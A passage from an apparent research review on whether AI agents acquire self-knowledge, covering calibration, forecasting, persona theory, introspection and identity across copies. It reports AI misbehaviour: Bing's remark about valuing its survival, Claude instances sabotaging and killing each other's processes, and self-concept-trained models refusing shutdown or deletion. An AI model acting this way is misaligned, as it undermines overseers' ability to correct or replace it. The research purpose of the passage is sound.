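where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honest estimates. If the true chance is 20%, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.35. Hathidara tried four variants of this reward, each with an extra term to keep the stated values from bunching together or collapsing to 0 or 1.

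Over whole attempts, a baseline that used only the step number, lowering its confidence at every step, matched or beat every version of trained confidence. Failed attempts in ALFWorld last much longer than successful ones, so a step late in an attempt probably belongs to a failure. The baseline can therefore predict failure without any information about the agent.

Over the first three steps, when a warning would save the most, the rule was no better than chance. In those steps, the training raised AUROC from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the variant. Over whole attempts, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but much of the drop came from learning that success is rare.

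The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. When it attempted the same task several times, training didn't make it detectably better at telling the successful attempts from the failures. In a second game, TextWorld, it improved at this in the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full attempt. Each version of the agent was trained only once, so small differences between versions are weak evidence.

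These experiments show that an agent can learn to estimate its limits if trainers reward it for accurate estimates. Like the work on robots with built-in self-models, they don't show that the ability emerges just because it would be useful. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) doesn't test this either. It rewarded two small models for giving the same answer each time they were asked whether they could do a task. The models got better at recognising unanswerable questions, but a model that gave the same wrong answer all eight times would have earned the full reward.

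Hathidara's control is more relevant. It received rewards for completing tasks and for stating its confidence in the right format, but not for the accuracy of that confidence. Its early discrimination barely changed, from 0.689 to 0.708. We'd expect this if the stated confidence was useless to the agent, since it had no effect on what the agent did next. The control's success rate didn't improve either, so it may have learned too little for this to be a strong test.

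### Did training ever make giving up worthwhile?

Knowing its limits might be useless to an agent in training, even though it clearly helps whoever pays for the tokens. Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. An agent with a 2% chance of success can expect 0.02 if it continues and nothing if it gives up. It should therefore continue however poor its chances are, so estimating them wouldn't change its decision. The estimate isn't useful in this setting by the standard of the four conditions, though the same agent would need it in deployment.

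A penalty for continuing gives an agent a reason to learn its limits. If finishing an attempt carries a penalty equal to a tenth of the reward for success, the agent should give up whenever its chance of success is below 10%, so it benefits from telling a 5% chance from a 15% chance. Agents in training often have limits on tokens or steps, but a limit gives an agent a reason to stop early only if it can use the remaining tokens or steps on something else.

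Estimates of success could be useful in other ways. An agent that doubts its first approach can try another, or run more tests before submitting. This should create some training pressure to estimate success accurately even when attempts are not penalized, and may explain why most models are better than chance at telling tasks they will complete from tasks they will fail. But an agent can also run the tests every time, without estimating whether it needs to.

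Imitation could also make models overoptimistic. Demonstrations of successful work rarely show someone recognising that a task is hopeless and stopping, so a model that learns from them would tend to continue as if it will succeed. None of the studies tests this, but it would explain why Barkan and colleagues found that models were still overconfident after repeated failures in their own context.

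Researchers could test the usefulness argument directly by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, giving both a command for giving up, and rewarding neither for accurate estimates. Only one copy would lose reward for each step it takes. If the argument is right, that copy should become better at telling which of its attempts will fail. Giving up more often would not be enough evidence, since the copy could do that without any better information about itself. The tasks should include some that this model finds hard and similar models find easy, because otherwise the agent could do well by learning which tasks are hard for all models.

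### Was the information available?

An agent can't be expected to predict something if its weights and context contain no information about it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models in April 2026 to inspect a software bug and predict how many tokens they would use to fix it. The correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Some of this error was unavoidable, because when the same model fixed the same bug four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the difference could be as large as 30-fold.

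Agents learn more about a task by trying it than by thinking about it. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (August 2026) reported that the cost of a single run of a new task alone predicted the cost of further runs with a correlation of 0.72. A robot similarly learns about its body by moving, but an agent's trial run may cost as much as the task itself.

Once a run is under way, the agent has evidence about how many tokens it will use, but it doesn't fully use that evidence. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program to forecast token use from the record of a run. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench, the program's average error before the run began was 144,000 tokens, slightly better than the agent's 152,000. During the run, the program's error fell to 80,000 and the agent's to 126,000. The agent's forecast ranges were also too narrow. On a set of tasks that the researchers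 ran repeatedly, the ranges it gave at the start were supposed to contain the actual token use 90% of the time but did so 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the program.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the agent, because the program had learned from many earlier runs and been given their costs. It is still informative, because the agent and the program differed more in training than in access to the current run. An agent trained on its own results might therefore make much better use of the same record. Limited access explains some of the errors before a task starts, but it can't explain why the agent's estimates are still so poor halfway through.

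### Self-knowledge that goes out of date

Even accurate self-knowledge can become outdated. Most pretraining text about AI describes earlier and weaker models, and a model's abilities change with further training after it has read that text. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 20% to 60% during reinforcement learning, an estimate that was accurate at the start will end up 40 percentage points too low. Training a model on its own record can cause the same problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on records of its behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour but also changed how it behaved, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

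However, outdated descriptions of weaker predecessors can't be the main reason these models are overconfident, because relying on them should make a model underestimate how often it will succeed. Outdated descriptions better explain errors about speed.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three recent models on 222 tasks in October 2026, asking each model how long a task would take it and then timing a separate run. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median actual time was 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasts were too high for 63%, 66% and 83% of tasks, respectively. They rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the models could tell long tasks from short ones. Sol had reasonable information about the tasks but much worse information about its own speed, and its forecasts were about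 three times too long on average.

Two earlier models show that an outdated or borrowed guess can look like self-knowledge. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted that most programming tasks would take them about an hour and a half. Opus seemed well calibrated because it took 85 minutes on average, but GPT-5.5 took only 17.5 minutes. Both also overrated the quality of their finished work by an average of 20 percentage points.

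Training cannot make a model's estimate of its speed permanently accurate, because that speed depends partly on the computers that run the model. An agent has to get this information while it works, and the newest models can do so if they have a clock. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-6 Astra to work for a set time, it finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, although its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9. It could respond to a clock reading without accurately predicting its own behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 could also check the time, but it finished within 5% of the requested time in only 4% of runs.

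Without a clock, the models estimated elapsed time about as poorly as they estimated how full their context was. When the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues from records of finished runs, Sol's typical error in estimating how long it had worked grew from 7% to a factor of 5.4.

For success rates, the equivalent of a clock would be an up-to-date record of the agent's own results on similar tasks. *LocoFormer*'s walking policy keeps its self-knowledge current in much the same way, by inferring what body it has from its recent movements. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did something similar when it became more cautious after a few failed contracts. But most agents begin each task with no record of how the last one turned out, and many never find out whether their work was correct.

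## How much of a language model's self-description comes from text?

The walking policy in *LocoFormer* could learn about its body only from its own movements, but a language model can also learn what to say about itself from text. Its pretraining data include descriptions of AI systems, people's descriptions of themselves, and fiction about robots. Post-training adds example answers in the voice of an AI assistant. Even an accurate self-description is therefore weak evidence that control has produced a self-model.

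Word counts show that some of a language model's self-description comes from the data developers use to train assistants. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the phrase "as an AI language model" is common in that data but never occurs in the Pile, a 383-billion-token collection of pretraining text, and is rare in Dolma, another such collection.

### Playing a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a part. A base model continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely. If the text introduces a helpful AI assistant and then reaches the assistant's turn to speak, the model will likely write what such an assistant would say, and "I" will refer to that character. Most characters who say "I" in the training data are human, with bodies and a fear of death. This would explain why Microsoft's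 Bing chatbot once told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions as an example. A person playing it picks an object and sticks to it, but a model can answer every question without having picked one. If the other player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the same answers. The reply therefore doesn't describe any earlier state of the model. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model avoids this problem if it writes the object down in hidden reasoning.

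They were writing about base models and were unsure how far the idea applied after post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that it still largely applies. In their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI system behaves. They note that a direction in the activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

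The persona account predicts that models will sometimes describe themselves in ways that fit a character but not a computer program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". OpenAI's o3 sometimes reported that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

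The account also predicts that text can make a self-description true. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. So if a model describes itself as cautious and does behave cautiously, it may have learned both from the same documents. Developers can also give a model a self-conception on purpose, as *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) did with short question-and-answer dialogues.

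Information from text could still form part of a self-model. Suppose a network represents the Assistant as careless with dates, and this leads the agent to double-check dates. The network would be using information about the system to choose the system's actions. But it would have acquired that information by learning to predict text, so this self-model wouldn't support the usefulness argument.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip that would decide the Assistant's next task, it gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task the Assistant preferred, 88% in one case. The base model typically gave that result a probability close to 50%, so post-training had affected text outside the Assistant's turn. They also expect that much longer post-training could teach a model goals and abilities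 that don't come from any character. If so, agents with a lot of reinforcement learning are the most likely to have self-knowledge that didn't come from text.

### Predictions that fit any assistant

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether what models say about themselves predicts what they do. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while acting as an agent. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and they measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in that subject when a user disagreed.

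The model then predicted its own rate for each condition. Its score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so it scored well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave way more often. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero, as Llama-3.3-70B did for sycophancy when it predicted that it would not give way in any subject.

There were nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and three of them took the tests both with and without reasoning. The average correlations were low:

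| Information available | Model's prediction about itself | Its prediction about capable AI agents in general | Prediction from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of other models' predictions about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (outside analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of other models' predictions about themselves) |

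Even the best self-predictions were poor, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between conditions. With the exact questions, the models did about as well when they answered for AI agents in general (the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.03). The average of other models' answers did better, but averaging gives it an advantage by cancelling out random errors. A fairer comparison matches each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and 0.25 with that of the others.

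The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which was told which model it was analysing and given that model's record in other conditions. When the models received the same record, their predictions about themselves were worse than Claude Sonnet 4's by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). Claude Sonnet 4 is probably more capable than some of the smaller models, so part of its lead may just reflect skill at interpreting data. But any useful private information the models had about themselves wasn't enough to make up the difference.

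These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing specific for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the share of the reliable variation that is specific to each model:

1 − (r/c)²

The share of the reliable variation in a model's measured rates that other models' average rates don't explain is 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the two sets of rates and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. It was about 4% for a test of ability in different subjects, because models mostly did badly on the same subjects. An agent that predicts its successes better than chance, as most did in Barkan and colleagues' experiments, may therefore have information about which tasks are hard for any model and little about itself in particular.

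The share reached 97% in evaluations where agents had to follow a company's policies. Self-predictions were poor there too, though the models saw only the opening of each task and would have had to forecast a long interaction.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This fits the persona account, since we would expect a helpful and honest character to deny behaving badly. But if the Assistant's traits determine what the model does, the Assistant must also be a poor judge of those traits.

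Models' self-descriptions also mostly fail to match people's impressions of them. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters judged nine models, and the models' self-descriptions were either unrelated to these ratings or opposite to them on every trait except verbosity. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters found it the most guarded of the nine.

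Blandfort and Pawar found a small signal that could be self-knowledge. Models' predictions from the exact questions added some information beyond what could be predicted from other models' behaviour (partial correlation 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). But a model could also produce this correlation by interpreting the questions well, without knowing anything about itself.

They note that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. They also suggest that how often a model does something across many situations isn't represented in its computation at any one moment, so the model can't draw on that information when asked. Two of the four conditions, training pressure and access, are therefore missing. This means the poor predictions don't weaken the usefulness argument, though they show that fluent self-descriptions are no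 evidence for it.

### Can a model know itself better than others can?

Other researchers have found that models know some things about themselves. The dispute is mostly over whether models have privileged access, which means knowing something about oneself that an outside observer could not infer as well from the same evidence.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about single answers instead of general tendencies. A typical question was what the second character of the model's reply would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". Without extra training, models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B on correct answers about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new types of task, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time,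 and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being better at the task in general.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, without any questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally, for example arriving at "Fuji" and then reading off the second letter, "u". This would explain why it couldn't predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story it would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own sycophancy.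 It correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour in words. The models could then describe it, for instance by stating that the code they write is insecure.

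Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise an objection to each result. Pretraining text may already link unsafe code with statements about producing it, so a model trained to write such code could learn to describe itself from that link. The persona account would explain this in much the same way, since training would select a character who writes insecure code and talks like someone who does. Binder and colleagues' result might arise because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its guesses will fit its own behaviour best even if they use no private information.

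To control for similarity, Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For pairs of sentences, they compared two measures of which one a model prefers. The direct measure is the difference in the probabilities that the model assigns to them:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, but they did not. The correlation between answers and probabilities was never above 0.25, even within the same model, and similarity between models explained it, with no extra advantage when a model's answers were compared with its own probabilities.

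This is good evidence that models don't use their own probabilities to answer questions about grammar. It is less decisive against Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction. A direct test would be to train a near-twin of Llama to predict Llama and see whether it also reached 48.5%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the middle position that models predict themselves better than other models can because the predictor and the model it predicts have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't require any awareness of how they process information.

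The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used four tasks, such as predicting a particular word in one's next answer and identifying which of several similar prompts had produced a given response. Without special training, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But a model is more like itself than like an average of other models, so the similarity objection applies here too.

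Naphade and colleagues also gave models ethical dilemmas. They asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. These predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. The request for a prediction may simply have made the model process the dilemma more thoroughly. Their analysis of a smaller model suggests this, because the request spread that model's attention more widely over the text.

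Models' explanations of their answers provide some further evidence for privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. But the comparison explanations came only from other model families, so an explanation from a model in the same family might have helped as much.

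*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each to predict how both models would behave if a prompt were different. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. This result is more informative because the two come from different families, so similarity should have favoured self-prediction. However, both models are small, and Binder and colleagues found an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested.

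A model's self-report can also appear to describe its internal state when it only describes the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens from a model's probabilities. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the text.

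Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same weakness in tests where models learn to predict labels calculated from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the models or better. When the researchers shuffled the labels used to define the internal measurement, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did little better than they would have by always guessing the most common label.

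### What would count as acquired self-knowledge?

A self-model doesn't need privileged access. An engineer with a robot's full record of commands and joint readings could work out which motor is weak, perhaps more accurately than the robot's policy does. The policy would still have a self-model if it used information about the weak motor to walk. So the outside analyst's success doesn't rule out self-models in language models. Stronger evidence against them is that the models' predictions about themselves fitted other models almost equally well.

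To separate inherited self-knowledge from acquired self-knowledge, researchers need to find knowledge that is accurate, specific to the model and absent from its training text. They can do this by giving a model random traits. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options, such as two flats or two holidays, according to random preferences. The model could then report how much weight it gave to each feature, which it could not have learned from articles about AI because the weights were random.

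Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied how this ability develops. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences about a type of product, such as washing machines. The value of a product x to a character is

U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is one of five features, such as noise or price, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range, and pᵢ is the weight the character gives it. A model from the Qwen3 family with 32 billion parameters trained only on the characters' choices between pairs of products. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the weights.

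After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to make good choices long before it could accurately report how it made them. Its training did not reward accurate reports. Smaller models learned to choose about equally well but never learned to report accurately.

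The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. The model that reported accurately stored them five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reports badly, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became much more accurate. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use the preferences only if the preferences appear early enough. If so, a model could use its preferences well when choosing and still report them badly.

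They also measured which network components mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, in 32 pairs of models trained on new characters. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't, so accurate reports seem to depend partly on what drives the choices.

This knowledge is accurate and absent from the training text, but it is less clearly about the model. The preferences belong to invented characters, and a person who studied a stranger's purchases could learn the stranger's tastes without learning anything about themselves. The training also didn't involve control, because the model imitated correct choices and never had to deal with their results. Its accurate reports were therefore a by-product that didn't help it act.

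Researchers could test the usefulness argument by assigning weaknesses at random instead of tastes. They could train one copy of a model to make mistakes with dates and another to make mistakes with units of measurement, without describing these faults in words. Both copies would then practise mixed tasks by reinforcement learning, with a checking tool that slightly reduces their reward each time they use it. Next, the researchers would offer each copy a new kind of decision, such as which of two jobs to accept. If each avoided the jobs it was bad at, it would be using knowledge about itself that it couldn't have got from text and that went beyond a habit of checking certain tasks. Control copies with the same weaknesses could use the tool without a penalty, so they could check everything and would have little reason to learn where they go wrong. If the control copies chose jobs just as well,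 the self-knowledge would not depend on being useful.

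## What is the self when many copies of a model run at once?

If a model learned that it was bad with calendar dates, this would be true of every copy, because all the copies run on the same weights. But if it learned that its search tool was broken, this might be true of only one running copy. A robot's controller usually doesn't have to make this distinction, since it has one body to model.

Developers already run many copies together. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, the agents worked in parallel, wrote the formal statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. It's unclear whether an agent that checks another copy's statement is checking its own work. The two have separate contexts, so the checker won't repeat a slip that came from something only the writer had read.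 But they share weights, so they may also share a misunderstanding. For this reason, *One unbroken Claude, or a thousand glued together?* (datawitch, 2026) recommends reviewing code with a fresh context, preferably with a different family of models.

### What "I" could refer to

According to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) describes six boundaries that a model could draw around itself: one running instance, the weights, the persona, the model together with the program around it, the lineage of related models, or a collective of many instances.

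*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists four options the philosopher David Chalmers has considered for what we talk to when we use a language model: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance, and a thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a virtual instance to an online shopping cart. Several machines around the world may store the cart, but the customer deals with one persistent cart. A thread is roughly the series of hardware runs that carry on one conversation. In Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers argued that we talk to virtual entities tied to such threads, not to abstract models or pieces of hardware. Congdon thinks that searching for the interlocutor's physical location won't lead to an answer.

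Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, gives a reason not to identify the self with the hardware. A computer can stop after any token and resume a week later without changing the model's output, whereas a mouse running from a cat can't be paused. Shanahan expects any conception of selfhood that fits such a system to be "radically fractured".

The candidate definitions of the self have different implications for what happens when a process ends but the weights remain. Suppose a coding agent is halfway through renaming a function and has discovered that its search tool returns at most 50 results. The operator then ends the process and starts a new one with the same weights and an empty context to finish the job.

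| If "I" refers to | What happens to "I" |
|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing, because the file is unchanged |
| The running process | It ends, even if someone later replays its context |
| The conversation thread | It ends here, but it would continue if the new process received the transcript |
| The model family | Nothing |
| The goal | It continues, because the new process has the same task |
| The preferences | They continue, as far as they come from the weights |

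On all of these views of what "I" means, the new process lacks the information about the 50-result limit, and that is the loss that matters for finishing the job.

### A fleet of robots with one policy

The fairest comparison is with a fleet of robots that share a policy. *LocoFormer* came close to this by training one walking policy on many simulated bodies. Suppose a company runs 100 delivery robots on such a policy, and robot 7 has a weak left motor. The same weights control the other 99 robots, so robot 7 has to store the information about its motor in its own memory.

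The same division applies to language-model agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes each agent in a team as having its own local context and only a partial view of the task and the team. Tools, permissions and remaining budget can differ between instances, so each instance has to get this information from its context. Skills and habits, such as underestimating how many tokens a task will take, come from the weights the copies share, so training could give every copy accurate information about them.

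So an agent can control its actions better if it has information about both the weights and the instance and keeps track of which is which. Control therefore doesn't favour any single candidate for "I". Keeping the two kinds of information separate matters most when agents pool their experience. Suppose ten copies each attempt ten different tasks of the same kind, and the model's true success rate is 50%. A copy that uses only its own ten results will estimate the rate with a standard error of 16 percentage points (√(0.25/10)), whereas using all 100 results reduces this to 5 points (√(0.25/100)). Pooling helps because the success rate depends on weights that all the copies share. But robot 7 would veer further off course if it adopted a steering correction from robot 12, which has a weak right motor.

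An agent can use all this information without settling what "I" refers to. If the coding agent knows its process is about to end, it should leave a note about the 50-result limit. To do this well, it needs to predict that the next process will have the same skills but won't know what this one discovered. It should write the same note whether or not it counts the next process as itself.

The boundary does matter if it determines whose success the agent pursues. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that an agent's goals may be indexical, meaning they refer to whoever has them, as "finish my task" does. Two copies with that goal are separate agents, and neither has a reason to care whether the other succeeds.

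*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them initially knew about the others. Instances of every model tested quickly assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way, and began to sabotage each other's work. Some disabled the others' accounts or ran scripts that kept killing their processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Sharing weights was clearly not enough to make the instances act as one agent, but they may not have known that their rivals were copies, so we can't infer how they would treat a known copy.

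### What identical copies can't find out by themselves

If two instances of a model have the same weights and the same context, nothing inside either one distinguishes it from the other. Robots rarely have this problem, because even if two start with identical memories, differences between their motors will soon give them different experiences. Two identical coding agents with identical tools may have no such difference to detect.

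Anthropic observed 30 agents on the same model start building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". An agent with a good model of its own habits could have predicted this, because a name that seems obvious to one copy will seem obvious to the others. It could then have added random digits to make its own branch name unique.

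Randomness is a poor way to divide up work, however. If n copies each choose one of n jobs at random, the probability that they all choose different jobs is

n!/nⁿ

If each copy picks at random from a list with one job per copy, the chance that they all pick different jobs is 50% for two copies, 22% for three and about 0.04% for ten. If the harness numbers the copies, each can take the job with its own number, and no two will clash. An instance's number is therefore very useful for it to know, but it can't discover that number by examining its own workings. In terms of the four conditions, usefulness is high, but there is no access until something outside the copies breaks the symmetry between them.

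Interacting with other agents might still encourage self-models. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that an agent in a strategic situation has to model what others expect of it, so it needs a model of itself as others see it. This is plausible, and copies should find it unusually easy to predict one another. But the paper's evidence comes mainly from a model's reactions to artificial test scenarios, and doesn't show that the model learned about itself by dealing with other agents.

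### Teaching a model what it is

Training on descriptions of itself can also be enough to give a model a boundary for "I". In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho trained a separate version of each of five openly available models on each of five self-conceptions, for 25 versions in all. Each self-conception identified the model with its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences.

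For each self-conception, Hao and Ho used 1,200 short question-and-answer training dialogues explaining what "I" refers to, what counts as the same self, which changes it survives and when it ends. For example, the weights version learned that it is a specific set of parameters, wherever they run, and that it ends when no copy of them exists. Hao and Ho removed anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention, a value judgment or a claim about consciousness, and no dialogue taught the models to protect anything.

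In the modification scenarios, a maintainer proposes to end one of these five things, such as by replacing the parameters and deleting every copy of the old ones. The old and new arrangements both meet the team's requirements, and the model can approve or decline. The table gives the average share of refusals across the five models:

| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Trained to identify with it | Trained to identify with something else |
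|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| The running instance | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| The model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| The goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| The preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report that resistance rose by 45 percentage points in models trained on the weights self-conception and by 52 points in models trained on the instance self-conception, both compared with the untrained models. Their results for the individual models give smaller rises of 18 and 32 points. The reported figures are much closer to the gaps between models trained on each of these self-conceptions and models trained on the other four, which are 47 and 55 points.

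The conclusion depends on the comparison. In all five cases, models that had learned to identify with something resisted losing it more than models with a different self-conception did. But compared with the untrained models, resistance rose only for weights, instance and family. It didn't change for goals and fell slightly for preferences, where the untrained models already refused nearly every time. The untrained averages are less reliable because one of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, usually declined to decide. When asked about replacing its parameters, it reached a decision in only 9 of 64 answers.

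Instance training also had a much less specific effect than family training. After instance training, models refused to end the model family 72% of the time, up from 39%, and refused to replace the goal 85% of the time, up from 69%. Family training made models far more willing to give up everything except the family.

In the retention scenario, the model chooses three things for a second deployment to keep from the current one and ranks them. After weights training, models ranked the exact parameter values first in 90% of answers, compared with 5% before. Instance training raised the share that ranked the accumulated context first from 22% to 57%. Preference training had little effect on first choices, and the share that ranked preferences first rose from 2% to 5%.

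### When another copy survives

Hao and Ho also told the models about another deployment with the same parameters, memories, goals, preferences and tools, running as a separate process, and asked whether that deployment was "you". They then proposed shutting down the current deployment and giving its work to either that identical deployment or an unrelated one. They also proposed making an extra copy of the current deployment that would bring no practical benefit.

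| Training | Called the identical deployment "me" | Approved an identical substitute | Approved an unrelated substitute | Approved an extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The answers about the identical deployment are the least surprising, because the dialogues had taught the models almost exactly what to say. The answers about substitution are more informative. Models trained to identify with their weights usually refused permanent deletion, but usually approved of being shut down if the same weights would keep running elsewhere. Models trained to identify with their instance refused both substitutes, which is the consistent answer if "I" refers to something that ends when the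 process does.

The results for extra copies were less consistent. Before training, the average approval rate was 15%, almost entirely because of Gemma-4-31B-it, which approved 69% of the time. After training on any of the four self-conceptions that allow copies, Gemma's approval rate fell to 12% or less, while the other four models' rates rose.

In another scenario, the model had built its own successor. In 96% of answers, untrained models chose to make the successor a separate individual that follows the operator. After family, goal or preference training, this share fell to 41–46%, and 43–48% of answers chose to train the successor as a continuation of the model. After weights or instance training, about 85% of answers still chose a separate successor that follows the operator. This makes sense because a newly trained successor has neither the old weights nor the old process.

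The models also chose what a successor would learn about its identity. Given six sets of training examples, each based on a different self-conception, the trained models gave extra weight to the set that matched their own in 67 to 88% of answers. In another scenario, the successor could inherit the belief without the family, goal or preferences it referred to. Models trained to identify with one of these nearly always kept it in the successor and rarely chose to pass on the belief alone. But untrained models gave much the same answers about preferences, so training can't be the main cause of those answers.

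All of these were stated choices in written scenarios. No model could actually copy or protect itself, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The results still show that a description is enough to set a model's self-boundary and change its choices. The persona account would easily explain this, since we would expect a character who believes it is its weights to care about them. Control isn't part of the explanation, because the training never rewarded the models for the results of their actions.

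This kind of self-conception may have little to do with a self-model. Whether a coding agent learned to identify with its weights or with its process, it would still have to track its process's permissions and would still benefit from knowing what the weights do badly. If agents protect their copies, developers should check the training text for claims about identity before concluding that they do so because it is useful for control.

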